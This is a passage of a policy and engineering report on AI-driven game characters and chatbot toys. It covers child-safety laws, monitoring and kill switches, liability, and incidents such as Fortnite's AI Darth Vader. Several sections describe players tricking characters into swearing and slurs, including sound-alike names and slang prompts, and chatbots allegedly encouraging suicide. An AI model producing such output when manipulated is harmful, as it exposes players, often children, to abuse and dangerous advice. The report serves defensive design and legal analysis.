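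Refusing to discuss suicide can also do harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports don't prove that the chatbot prevented any harm, but they are a reason not to let a character simply change the subject.

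### California's SB 243

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, was the first US state law on companion chatbots with specific protections for minors. As enacted, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Whoever makes one available in California, the "operator", has these main duties:

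- Maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol.
- Tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- Remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
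- From July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that operators may have to analyze and keep sensitive conversations to detect suicidal thoughts. Doing so could conflict with privacy law and with a design like Fortnite's, in which Epic normally keeps no transcripts.

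### Whether a game character qualifies for the exemption

SB 243 exempts a bot that is a feature of a video game if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, [or] sexually explicit conduct", or keep up a dialogue on anything else unrelated to the game.

Some characters won't need the exemption. Fortnite's characters forget each conversation when the round ends, so they would have trouble sustaining a relationship, though the law doesn't define "multiple interactions". PUBG Ally is a harder case because its memory and small talk could both make it a companion chatbot and disqualify it from the exemption.

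The word "cannot" is hard to apply when a model writes the dialogue. A guard character limited to 300 prewritten lines cannot discuss self-harm if none of the lines mention it. If a model writes the guard's lines freely, the guard could always bring it up, because topic instructions and filters both fail occasionally. The law doesn't specify how many failures are too many.

A court would probably not demand perfection, because then almost no live-generating character could qualify. Newsom warned that AB 1064, a stricter bill he vetoed in 2025, could similarly amount to a total ban. California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains that the bill would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. If a court reads "cannot" as something like "very rarely does", the exemption depends on how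 well the filter works, and the developer would need test results to support its claim.

The exemption is also most likely to fail when a player is in crisis. If the filter misses a suicidal player's message and the guard discusses it, the conversation is evidence that the bot could discuss self-harm. A developer who relied on the exemption might then have no crisis protocol.

Roblox's rules create another problem, because they require a game's AI to encourage anyone who mentions self-harm to seek support. A character that does so has arguably discussed a topic related to self-harm, so a developer who follows this sensible rule could weaken its claim to the exemption.

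The best solution is probably for the game, rather than the character, to make the referral. SB 243 restricts what the bot can discuss, and a fixed on-screen message isn't one of the bot's replies. Roblox might still want the AI to respond, so a developer there should ask the company. Publishing a crisis protocol anyway would take little work and leave the developer in a much better position if a court rejected the exemption.

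### The California laws of September 2026

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Two of them directly concern AI characters.

#### Adam's Law

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, the bill passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. OpenAI supported it.

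Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. In the bill text published by CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news site, an operator must either determine users' ages through the state's age-signal system or give everyone the protections meant for children. For children, these settings apply unless a parent changes them:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over.
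- It sends no push notifications.
- One session can last an hour at most, and total use is limited to two hours a day.

The memory rule doesn't apply to information needed to keep a child safe, so it seems to allow the kind of safety flag described above.

Operators must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm. Others would pass an ordinary filter because they can be written without objectionable words. These include excessive flattery, claims of a special understanding of the child, and suggestions that the child needs to come back often. A toy that begged a child to stay could break this rule.

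The list makes SB 243's exemption more valuable to game studios, because Adam's Law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot. The law treats claims of being human or capable of emotion as outputs to prevent, so without the exemption the guard couldn't tell a child that he is human or afraid of the dark, both of which are normal things for a fictional character to say.

Under the bill text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. These rules are more flexible than CalMatters suggested when it reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

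Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and document how it reduced them. The first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before first release for products that come out later, and audits are then required every two years. The auditor's report must include the operator's tests of whether its safeguards work, which are much stronger evidence than the one-sentence description of a filter that Steam accepts. However, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including most game studios, are exempt from audits until 2032, and the public will see only a summary of each report.

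A child who suffers actual harm can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings or output rules. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. The deletion appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new protections begin, so California may briefly protect children less than it does now.

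#### The ban on chatbot toys

Until 1 January 2031, SB 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16 to play with, so the ban doesn't cover video games. The text also leaves the existing video game exemption unchanged. A teddy bear wouldn't qualify for that exemption, because the law's definition of a video game requires a screen.

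The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban is too broad and would deny children useful technology. Kumma's improvement after its suspension lends this some support, since it suggests that makers can fix these toys. But the later tests found similar faults in other toys, and a ban would keep children from using such toys before anyone discovers their faults.

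The ban may also have a gap, because it covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A toy maker could remove its bear's memory of earlier conversations and argue that the bear is now legal, but Kumma's worst conversations didn't depend on that kind of memory.

### New York and Italy

New York enacted its AI companion law, S-3008C, earlier in 2025 than California enacted SB 243. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm, and must tell users they are talking to an AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours. These duties cover adults as well as children. As enacted, the law has no exemption for games, but its definition of an AI companion refers to retaining a user's history, so a character that retains nothing about its players would probably fall outside it. The same character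 could be exempt in California because it stays on topic and in New York because it has no memory.

Italy relied on privacy law instead. In February 2023, its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app didn't check users' ages. In 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks it had since added were still deficient. European privacy law applies to any product that handles personal data, so a game studio couldn't avoid a similar order by keeping its characters on topic.

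## Monitoring and correcting the product after release

Once an AI character is talking to players, people can review its replies only after a player has heard them. Reviewers look for faults that the tests and filters missed, and the developer has to correct those faults before many more players run into them.

The developer can make this easier by starting with few players. Epic first offered its AI customer support chatbot to 1% of players on Fortnite's English-language support site, according to GameSpot's *After AI-Powered Darth Vader, Fortnite Introduces An AI Chatbot*.

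In the hypothetical game, about 10 bad replies a day get past a filter that catches 90% of them. If only 1% of players could talk to the characters, a bad reply would reach a player about every ten days, and ten reviewers could read all 10,000 daily replies. In two weeks, the reviewers would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one bad reply, and they would also learn what players talk about. A developer should have every reply read while the release is this small, because doing so soon becomes unaffordable.

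A first stage with few problems can be misleading. Few people make videos about a feature that 99% of their viewers can't use, so players may not start sharing tricks until later. It makes sense to expand in steps, perhaps to 10% and then 50%, and to decide beforehand which failures would stop the expansion.

### Logs and privacy

A useful log entry contains the player's message, the character's reply, the persona, any instructions added during play, the filter's score, and the versions of the model, voice and filter. A developer who has all of this can rerun the conversation 1,000 times to find out whether a bad reply is a fluke or happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the developer may have only a video clip that starts after the player's question.

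The same log contains things people wrote believing they were private. AI Dungeon's players were furious that staff read their private stories, and a contractor's leak later exposed some of the stories.

Epic keeps a transcript of a conversation with an AI character only when a player reports it, and it treats chat between players similarly. Nobody can look up past conversations, even for moderation, according to Epic Games' *Can I see Fortnite chat history and conversation transcripts?* According to Epic Games' *Voice and Text Reporting in Fortnite*, players can send Epic audio clips of one another, which Epic normally deletes after 14 days or when any resulting penalty ends, whichever is later.

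Keeping no transcripts means none can be leaked, but it also hides failures. Epic Games says its characters direct players who express thoughts of self-harm to professional help. If a character failed to do so, Epic would probably find out only if the distressed player reported it.

Reports go to Epic Games, so the designer responsible for the island may never learn which line caused a complaint. Epic gives designers analytics on how players engage with conversations, but these are unlikely to reveal a single bad reply.

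Developers have options between keeping every conversation and keeping none. A developer could store only numbers, such as how many replies the filter blocked, by category and model version. It could also keep the text for 24 hours and then delete whatever nobody reported, which would give players time to complain and a slower, more accurate model time to recheck every reply. A leak would then expose one day of conversations instead of years. For most games, the 24-hour log seems a better compromise than Epic's if very few staff can open it and players know it exists.

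### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Suppose 10 bad replies a day reach players and 5% of the affected players report them. The developer gets one genuine report every two days on average, by which time about 20 players have received a bad reply. The chance of a week passing without a report is about 3%.

Some reports will also be false. If players reported 1 in 100,000 good replies, perhaps as a joke, the developer would get about 10 false reports a day, or 20 for each genuine one. That is still few enough to read, and bad replies would be much more common among the reported replies than in a random sample.

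| What reviewers read | Replies read per day | Bad replies found |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 1,000 | One every 100 days |
| Player reports | About 10 | One every two days |
| The highest-scoring replies that passed the filter | 1,000 | Three a day, if the batch contains three of the ten |

Reading the replies that came closest to the filter's threshold is probably the best use of a reviewer's time. But this misses harmful replies that the classifier rated harmless, so reviewers should still read some replies chosen at random. Of the three methods, only random sampling also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the product fails.

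All of these methods are too slow when a streamer gets a character to say something vile. A clip can reach thousands of people within minutes, and some viewers will immediately try the same trick, so the developer needs an automatic alert that wakes someone up.

For example, suppose the game's filter normally blocks two slurs an hour. If those blocks came at random times, an alert triggered by six blocks in half an hour would go off by chance about once a month. Suppose hundreds of players then start trying a trick that makes the character attempt a slur, and the filter catches 90% of the attempts. The filter has about an even chance of blocking the first six, so the alert could go off before any player hears the word.

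If the trick gets past the filter every time, there are no blocks to count, so a second alert could trigger when an unusual phrase suddenly appears in messages from many players. Someone should also watch social media, especially on release day.

### Turning generation off

Whoever receives the alert needs a switch that stops live generation. The switch should work from the developer's servers, because a fix that players have to download could take hours or days to reach them. If the model runs on the player's computer, as PUBG Ally's does, the game has to check a setting online before it lets the character speak.

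Having several switches lets staff turn off one character, one language or one version of the model without shutting off generated dialogue throughout the game. Overnight staff should be able to use them without asking an executive, since using one by mistake only makes the dialogue duller for an hour.

The game also has to remain playable. If the only way through the city gates is to persuade the guard, turning him off traps everyone outside. Writers could give him 40 prewritten lines and a short menu of choices, and the game's code could open the gates for any player who has reached level 10. The game could use the same lines during an ordinary outage. Developers should test this fallback before release, with real players if possible, because an untested switch may break the quest.

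### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to Fortnite on Friday 16 May 2025. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their team and press a button to talk to him. Epic's *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) called this an "experimental feature". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the replies, and a model from the voice company ElevenLabs spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Jones's family had given its approval.

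Epic had taken many of the precautions described so far. According to Disney, which owns Star Wars, players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission. Players could report anything Vader said. In Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, Epic said it had built instructions and filters to prevent harmful replies.

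PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) gives the times of the main events that morning.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | The update goes live |
| By 8:30 | A clip of Vader swearing is circulating on X |
| About 9:10 | A user posts a clip of Vader using a homophobic slur |
| 11:19 | Epic announces that it has fixed the swearing |

In the first clip, the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking him about food. Vader repeated the swear words and told her that "such vulgarity does not become you". GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) cites leaked instructions to "never say or repeat any offensive word", which Vader broke by repeating hers.

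GamesRadar couldn't tell whether someone had edited the clip of the slur, but Epic responded as if it were genuine. Epic said Vader had been replying to a prompt about "carcinogens" and that it had fixed this too. PC Gamer suggests that the player had asked for British slang for cigarettes, which includes a word that is also a homophobic slur. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) says players also got him to use racist slurs.

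Other replies contained no forbidden words. Kotaku quotes one in which Vader called Pride Month "a fleeting celebration of identity" and told the player to "continue to cling to your delusions". In another clip, he told a player that he saw "little purpose" in a nearby, officially licensed Jeep. A filter for hate or sexual content would not catch the Jeep remark, but a company that licenses its cars to Epic might object to it.

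#### Whether better testing would have helped

Swearing at a character is one of the first things a tester would try, so Epic almost certainly foresaw it. Perhaps its testers did try, and Vader answered properly each time. If he repeated a swear word once in 1,000 attempts, there would be about a 90% chance that 100 tests would miss the problem. After release, a large number of players tried it in one morning, which would probably have been enough to expose even a failure that rare.

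A simple word list could have made up for this. Applied to Vader's replies before the voice model received them, it should have blocked both the swearing and the slur. Epic hasn't explained why its filters let them through.

A word list would not have blocked the Pride Month reply. It would also miss names such as "Mike Hawk", which PC Gamer mentions as another trick that seems to have worked on Vader. The name looks harmless in writing but sounds obscene when spoken. A developer of a talking character could check for such names by converting each reply into a phonetic spelling and comparing it with those of the forbidden phrases.

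#### How much a quick fix achieved

Epic said it fixed the swearing within 30 minutes of it happening in the game. If so, the fix was in place by about 9:00, roughly ten minutes before the slur clip appeared. Kotaku reports that players found other ways to get slurs after the swearing was fixed. In *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite*, Taylor-Hill described the company as quick to fix each slip while players kept finding workarounds.

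Thirty minutes is fast for a software fix, but each fix seems to have covered only the latest trick. Vader stayed in the game throughout, as far as Nintendo Life (2025) and the other reports show. Epic could instead have switched him to prewritten lines, tested a fix against many kinds of offensive language, and then turned generation back on.

Suppose users share a trick that produces 500 bad replies an hour. A fix after 30 minutes lets 250 through, while switching the feature off after five minutes lets through about 42. Switching it off would have left Epic's Star Wars update without one of its main attractions for a few hours, which seems justified in a game with so many young players.

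Epic did have one automatic response. Game File reports that Vader would eventually leave the team if a player repeatedly tried to make him break his rules, and the player couldn't recruit him again that session. This is a good way to stop one determined person, and it is a fairly mild penalty for a player the game misjudges, but it doesn't stop a large number of people who each try a trick once.

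### "Nothing, Forever" and its backup model

A 2023 failure on "Nothing, Forever" had a different cause. The show was an endless animated parody of the sitcom Seinfeld that Mismatch Media made and streamed on Twitch. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the dialogue, and no human checked it before viewers heard it.

The show normally used a version of GPT-3 called Davinci. In February 2023, Davinci had an outage and the show began to behave oddly, so the team switched to Curie, a less capable version. The character based on Jerry Seinfeld then made transphobic remarks during a stand-up routine, and Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks.

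The team blamed the switch to Curie and said the show would no longer use it, according to WIN.gg. But the dialogue was also unmoderated, though Mismatch had believed that OpenAI's moderation tools were checking it. Davinci could have produced a similar routine, and no filter would have stopped it. The Verge Today reports that even after working on the problem, the creators couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't happen again.

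### Checking fallbacks and updates

Every model that can write a character's lines needs the same tests and filters as the main one, including a backup that the developer expects to use rarely. The simplest way to ensure that every reply is filtered is to put one filter at the last point before the player, where replies from all the models have to pass through it. If each model has its own filter, somebody will eventually add a model without one.

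The filter can also go down. If the hypothetical game released replies unchecked for an hour, about 42,000 would go out, including about four bad ones, compared with an average of 0.4 in a normal hour. Players who noticed the outage could cause many more bad replies. The game should use prewritten lines whenever the filter doesn't respond in time.

A planned update gives the developer more time to prepare. One approach goes like this:

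1. Run the old test cases and a set of new ones on the updated model, with the real personas and filter.
2. Let both models answer the same players' messages for a few days, but play only the old model's replies. A grader compares the two sets.
3. Give the new model to 1% of players, then to more.
4. Keep the old version ready, so that staff can switch back within minutes.

The second step tests the new model on real messages without exposing anyone to its mistakes. However, it roughly doubles the cost of generating text while it lasts, and it can't show how players would have responded to the new replies.

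A studio that rents its model should use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and find out when the provider plans to retire that version. Otherwise the model may change without the studio deciding to change it, and the fourth step will be impossible once the old version is gone.

The voice needs testing as well. Epic used ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 for Vader and now uses V4 Turbo for the characters on players' islands. A new voice model could pronounce a name differently or give a neutral line a sneering tone, and a test that checks only the text would miss both.

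### Incidents in 2026

The press does not seem to have reported a Vader-like failure by an AI character on a published Fortnite island or in a Roblox game in 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the characters are safe. Epic's filters may have improved since 2025. However, a shopkeeper character made by an unknown designer also attracts far fewer streamers than Darth Vader did, and Epic doesn't keep the transcripts that would show how often such characters fail.

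In August, the Japanese company SpiralAI released RyzaChat, a mobile game in which players talk to Ryza, the heroine of the Atelier Ryza games. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that some players got explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies by wording their messages to produce them. SpiralAI said these players had violated its terms of service, asked players to stop, and said it would work with the authorities on serious cases.

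A warning may put off some people, but the trick still works for anyone who ignores the warning. A developer should treat each successful trick as a fault to fix, even if the player broke the rules to find it.

People had also posted pictures and videos of Ryza that resembled the game but that SpiralAI had not made. The company suspected they were AI-generated. Fakes like these give developers another reason to keep short-lived logs, which they can use to check whether their character really said the line in a shocking clip. Without logs, staff may spend hours trying to reproduce something that never happened, or dismiss a real failure as a fake.

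People outside the company sometimes find the fault. In November, NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that its maker advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cat described massacres in detail and defined gang rape. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores, but Amazon was still selling it when Tangermann wrote.

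Retailers can stop new sales, but they can't change the toy cats that families already own. If the replies come from an online model, the maker can correct them or turn them off remotely, and should do so promptly whether or not the law requires it to correct defects. A toy that can't receive updates would need a physical recall, and many parents would never hear of it.

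## Who is legally liable for what the product says or makes

Suppose a twelve-year-old tells an AI-driven guard in a video game that she has to clean the bathroom before she can go on playing. The guard recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, and she spends two nights in hospital. Her family could sue the studio, the model provider and possibly the store that sold the game. What they would have to prove depends on where they live and the kind of claim they bring.

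### Five kinds of claim

In a negligence claim, the family must show that the studio owed the girl reasonable care, that it failed to provide that care, and that this failure caused her injury. The two sides would argue mostly about what a sensible studio does, for example whether it filters dangerous advice and acts on complaints.

Under strict product liability, the studio can lose even if it was careful. The family must prove that the game was defective and that the defect injured the girl. In many US states, this claim overlaps with negligence because a court may judge a design by whether a safer one was feasible.

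Defamation law protects reputation. If the guard told a player that a real, named teacher had stolen from a charity, the teacher could sue. In the United States, the teacher would have to show that the statement was false, that someone could take it as fact, and that the studio was at least negligent. A public figure would have to show that the studio knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. In England, the studio would have to prove that the statement was true.

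Consumer law bans misleading and unfair business practices, so these claims often concern what a company promised. A studio that advertised the guard as safe for all ages, knowing that he wasn't, would be an obvious target. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, a bridal designer similarly claims that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant. Regulators can sue too, as Virginia and Oregon have done over Grok.

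Copyright law would apply if the guard sang most of a current pop song. The copyright owner wouldn't have to prove that the studio meant to copy it. A US court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work without proof of financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful.

Many bad replies fit none of these claims. If the guard calls a player a slur, the player usually has no injury, damaged reputation or broken promise to sue over, so the store's rules matter more than the courts for that kind of output.

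### Blaming the chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its website's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund.

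Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal member saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

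The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. In games, it applies most directly to support chatbots like Epic's, because a player who believes a chatbot's promise of a refund is relying on the company. It applies less directly to a guard character who promises a reward, because the player knows the guard is fictional.

California has written part of this principle into law. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both the model provider and the studio, but neither is automatically liable. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that something else caused it.

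### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered, so a studio can't avoid the directive by running the guard on its own servers.

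A game released in 2025 normally stays under the old rules. But a substantial modification after the deadline can bring it under the new ones, even if the studio makes the change through a software update. Replacing the guard's model might qualify if it created a new kind of danger that the studio had not foreseen in its original risk assessment.

#### Who pays, and for what

The studio counts as the manufacturer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without proof of fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The model provider can also be liable if its model was a defective component. If the studio is outside the EU, the family may be able to sue an importer or the studio's authorized representative. A distributor becomes liable if it doesn't identify a responsible company within a month of being asked.

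The directive recognizes only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes

Here is how that would apply to some things the guard might do.

| What happens | Does the directive recognize the damage? |
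|---|---|
| A girl inhales gas after following his cleaning advice | Yes |
| A player develops diagnosed depression after months of cruel replies | Yes, but proving the cause would be hard |
| His game actions corrupt a player's family photos | Yes |
| He calls a player a slur, and the player is upset | No |
| He falsely calls a real teacher a thief | No, though the teacher could sue for defamation |
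| A player loses money on his investment tip | No |

An offensive line therefore doesn't qualify on its own, however disgusting it is. The player would need to have a medically recognized condition and show that the guard's defect caused it.

#### When a product is defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how the company presents the product, how people can foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A teddy bear for six-year-olds must therefore meet a higher standard than a war game for adults. Asking a talking toy about matches is a foreseeable use, as PIRG's testers showed.

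It is less clear whether bad advice can count as a defect. The directive's introductory text excludes information itself, such as the contents of an e-book. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided that wrong advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

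A studio could argue that the guard's cleaning tip is information too, but the family probably has the better argument. The newspaper only carried advice that a person had written, while the game's software produced the dangerous answer itself. The directive also explicitly covers AI systems, many of which can harm people only through what they generate. The Court of Justice may have to decide.

#### Getting hold of the evidence

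A family can't normally see the studio's filter scores or test results. Once the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the studio to disclose the relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the studio refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If the product is so complex that the family would have excessive difficulty proving its case, the court must presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, once the family shows that it was likely. The studio can rebut any of these presumptions.

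That last presumption could matter for language models, because asking the guard the girl's question again in court would prove little. A log of the original conversation would help the family more.

#### Updates

Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defense doesn't cover software or updates still under their control, or a failure to provide an update needed for safety. A studio that can replace the guard's filter at any time therefore has to keep his output safe after release. The studio isn't responsible if a player never installs a safety update it offered.

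A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may limit this defense. The defense would rarely help with an AI character, because researchers have already described most of the ways such characters fail. The studio also can't exclude liability in its terms of service.

#### Enactment by member states

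A directive takes effect through national laws. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025, but a family cannot sue under a draft. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each government has notified, and a studio should check it for every large market.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a family there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Judges would apply the existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive where the wording allows. For a while, families with the same injury could have different rights depending on their country.

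The directive also leaves gaps that a second law was meant to fill. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the case for a new attempt. One difficulty is dividing responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still split in October. Until they agree, people whom an AI defames or cheats out of money have to rely on national law.

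### Whether a chatbot is a product in the United States

American product liability law developed around things like cars and water heaters. Courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas and words, including those in video games. A family suing over something a chatbot wrote therefore has to explain why the chatbot is different.

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about the Game of Thrones character described earlier. Megan Garcia sued the company that runs Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue.

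Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, not from the ideas it expressed. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also about design choices, including the lack of age checks and reporting tools and the characters made to seem human. The ruling gives developers a practical reason to take those features seriously, because a family can challenge the lack of a reporting tool without arguing about any particular sentence.

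She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, since the company had released something with foreseeable risks that it could control. Google also had to stay in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and supplied computing services the app needed to run. If so, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component.

The judge decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if proven, would be enough to support her claims. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning, which other judges don't have to follow.

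#### The OpenAI lawsuits

Many more cases now concern ChatGPT. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Adam first used it as a study aid, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. The Raines rely on strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

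In February 2026 a San Francisco court put 12 such cases under joint management, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court filing on eight of them. Five involve deaths, and three of the dead were adults, whom stronger protection for children would not have covered.

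By December the number had grown to 33. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law, while the families say it was designed to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes this dispute as central to the cases, and it was still unresolved on 1 December.

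In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT played a part in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the overlap with the state cases was too small to justify waiting for them. The ruling lets the case go forward but doesn't decide who should win.

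OpenAI's argument would apply better to a subscription chatbot than to most games and toys. A plush cat with a speaker inside is plainly a product, and a game that players buy and download looks more like one than ChatGPT does. A free online game that changes every week is harder to classify.

Even if a court treats something as a product, the injured person must still show that the defect caused the harm. A widow is suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone. A child injured by following a guard's cleaning advice presents a simpler case, because nobody else's crime comes between the reply and the injury.

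### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment could defeat many of these claims, whatever a court decides about products. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its characters said, and compared the characters to non-player characters in video games. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

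Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output is speech at that stage. She reasoned that the company had shown that chatbots resemble protected media, but not that the resemblance makes their output speech. A writer who scripts a cruel line for a guard has chosen to express something, but it is less clear who, if anyone, has done so when a model generates the line.

A game studio might do better with this argument than Character Technologies did, because people wrote the guard's persona, the plot and the game world. But the more the studio stresses its control over what the guard says, the harder it is for the studio to claim it had no part in a harmful reply.

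AEI argues in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that the ruling is a mistake because chatbots communicate with people in words. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway's analysis was cursory and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. These objections are serious, but calling the output speech wouldn't end every case, since people can sue over defamation, which is also speech. The same dispute has reached the Florida State case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply to OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

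Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If one Fortnite player insults another in chat, Section 230 usually protects Epic.

Section 230 probably doesn't protect Epic when an AI character produces the insult. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A company whose model composes a new sentence seems to fit that description easily. The two politicians who wrote the law, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have both said it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

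The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what others wrote, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. This argument is stronger when the AI quotes a source word for word, or when a character repeats a false accusation that a player has just typed. It is weak for the guard's cleaning advice, which nobody else supplied. Character Technologies did not base its motion in *Garcia* on Section 230, so the ruling doesn't address whether Section 230 applies. A developer shouldn't count on its protection.

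### False statements about real people

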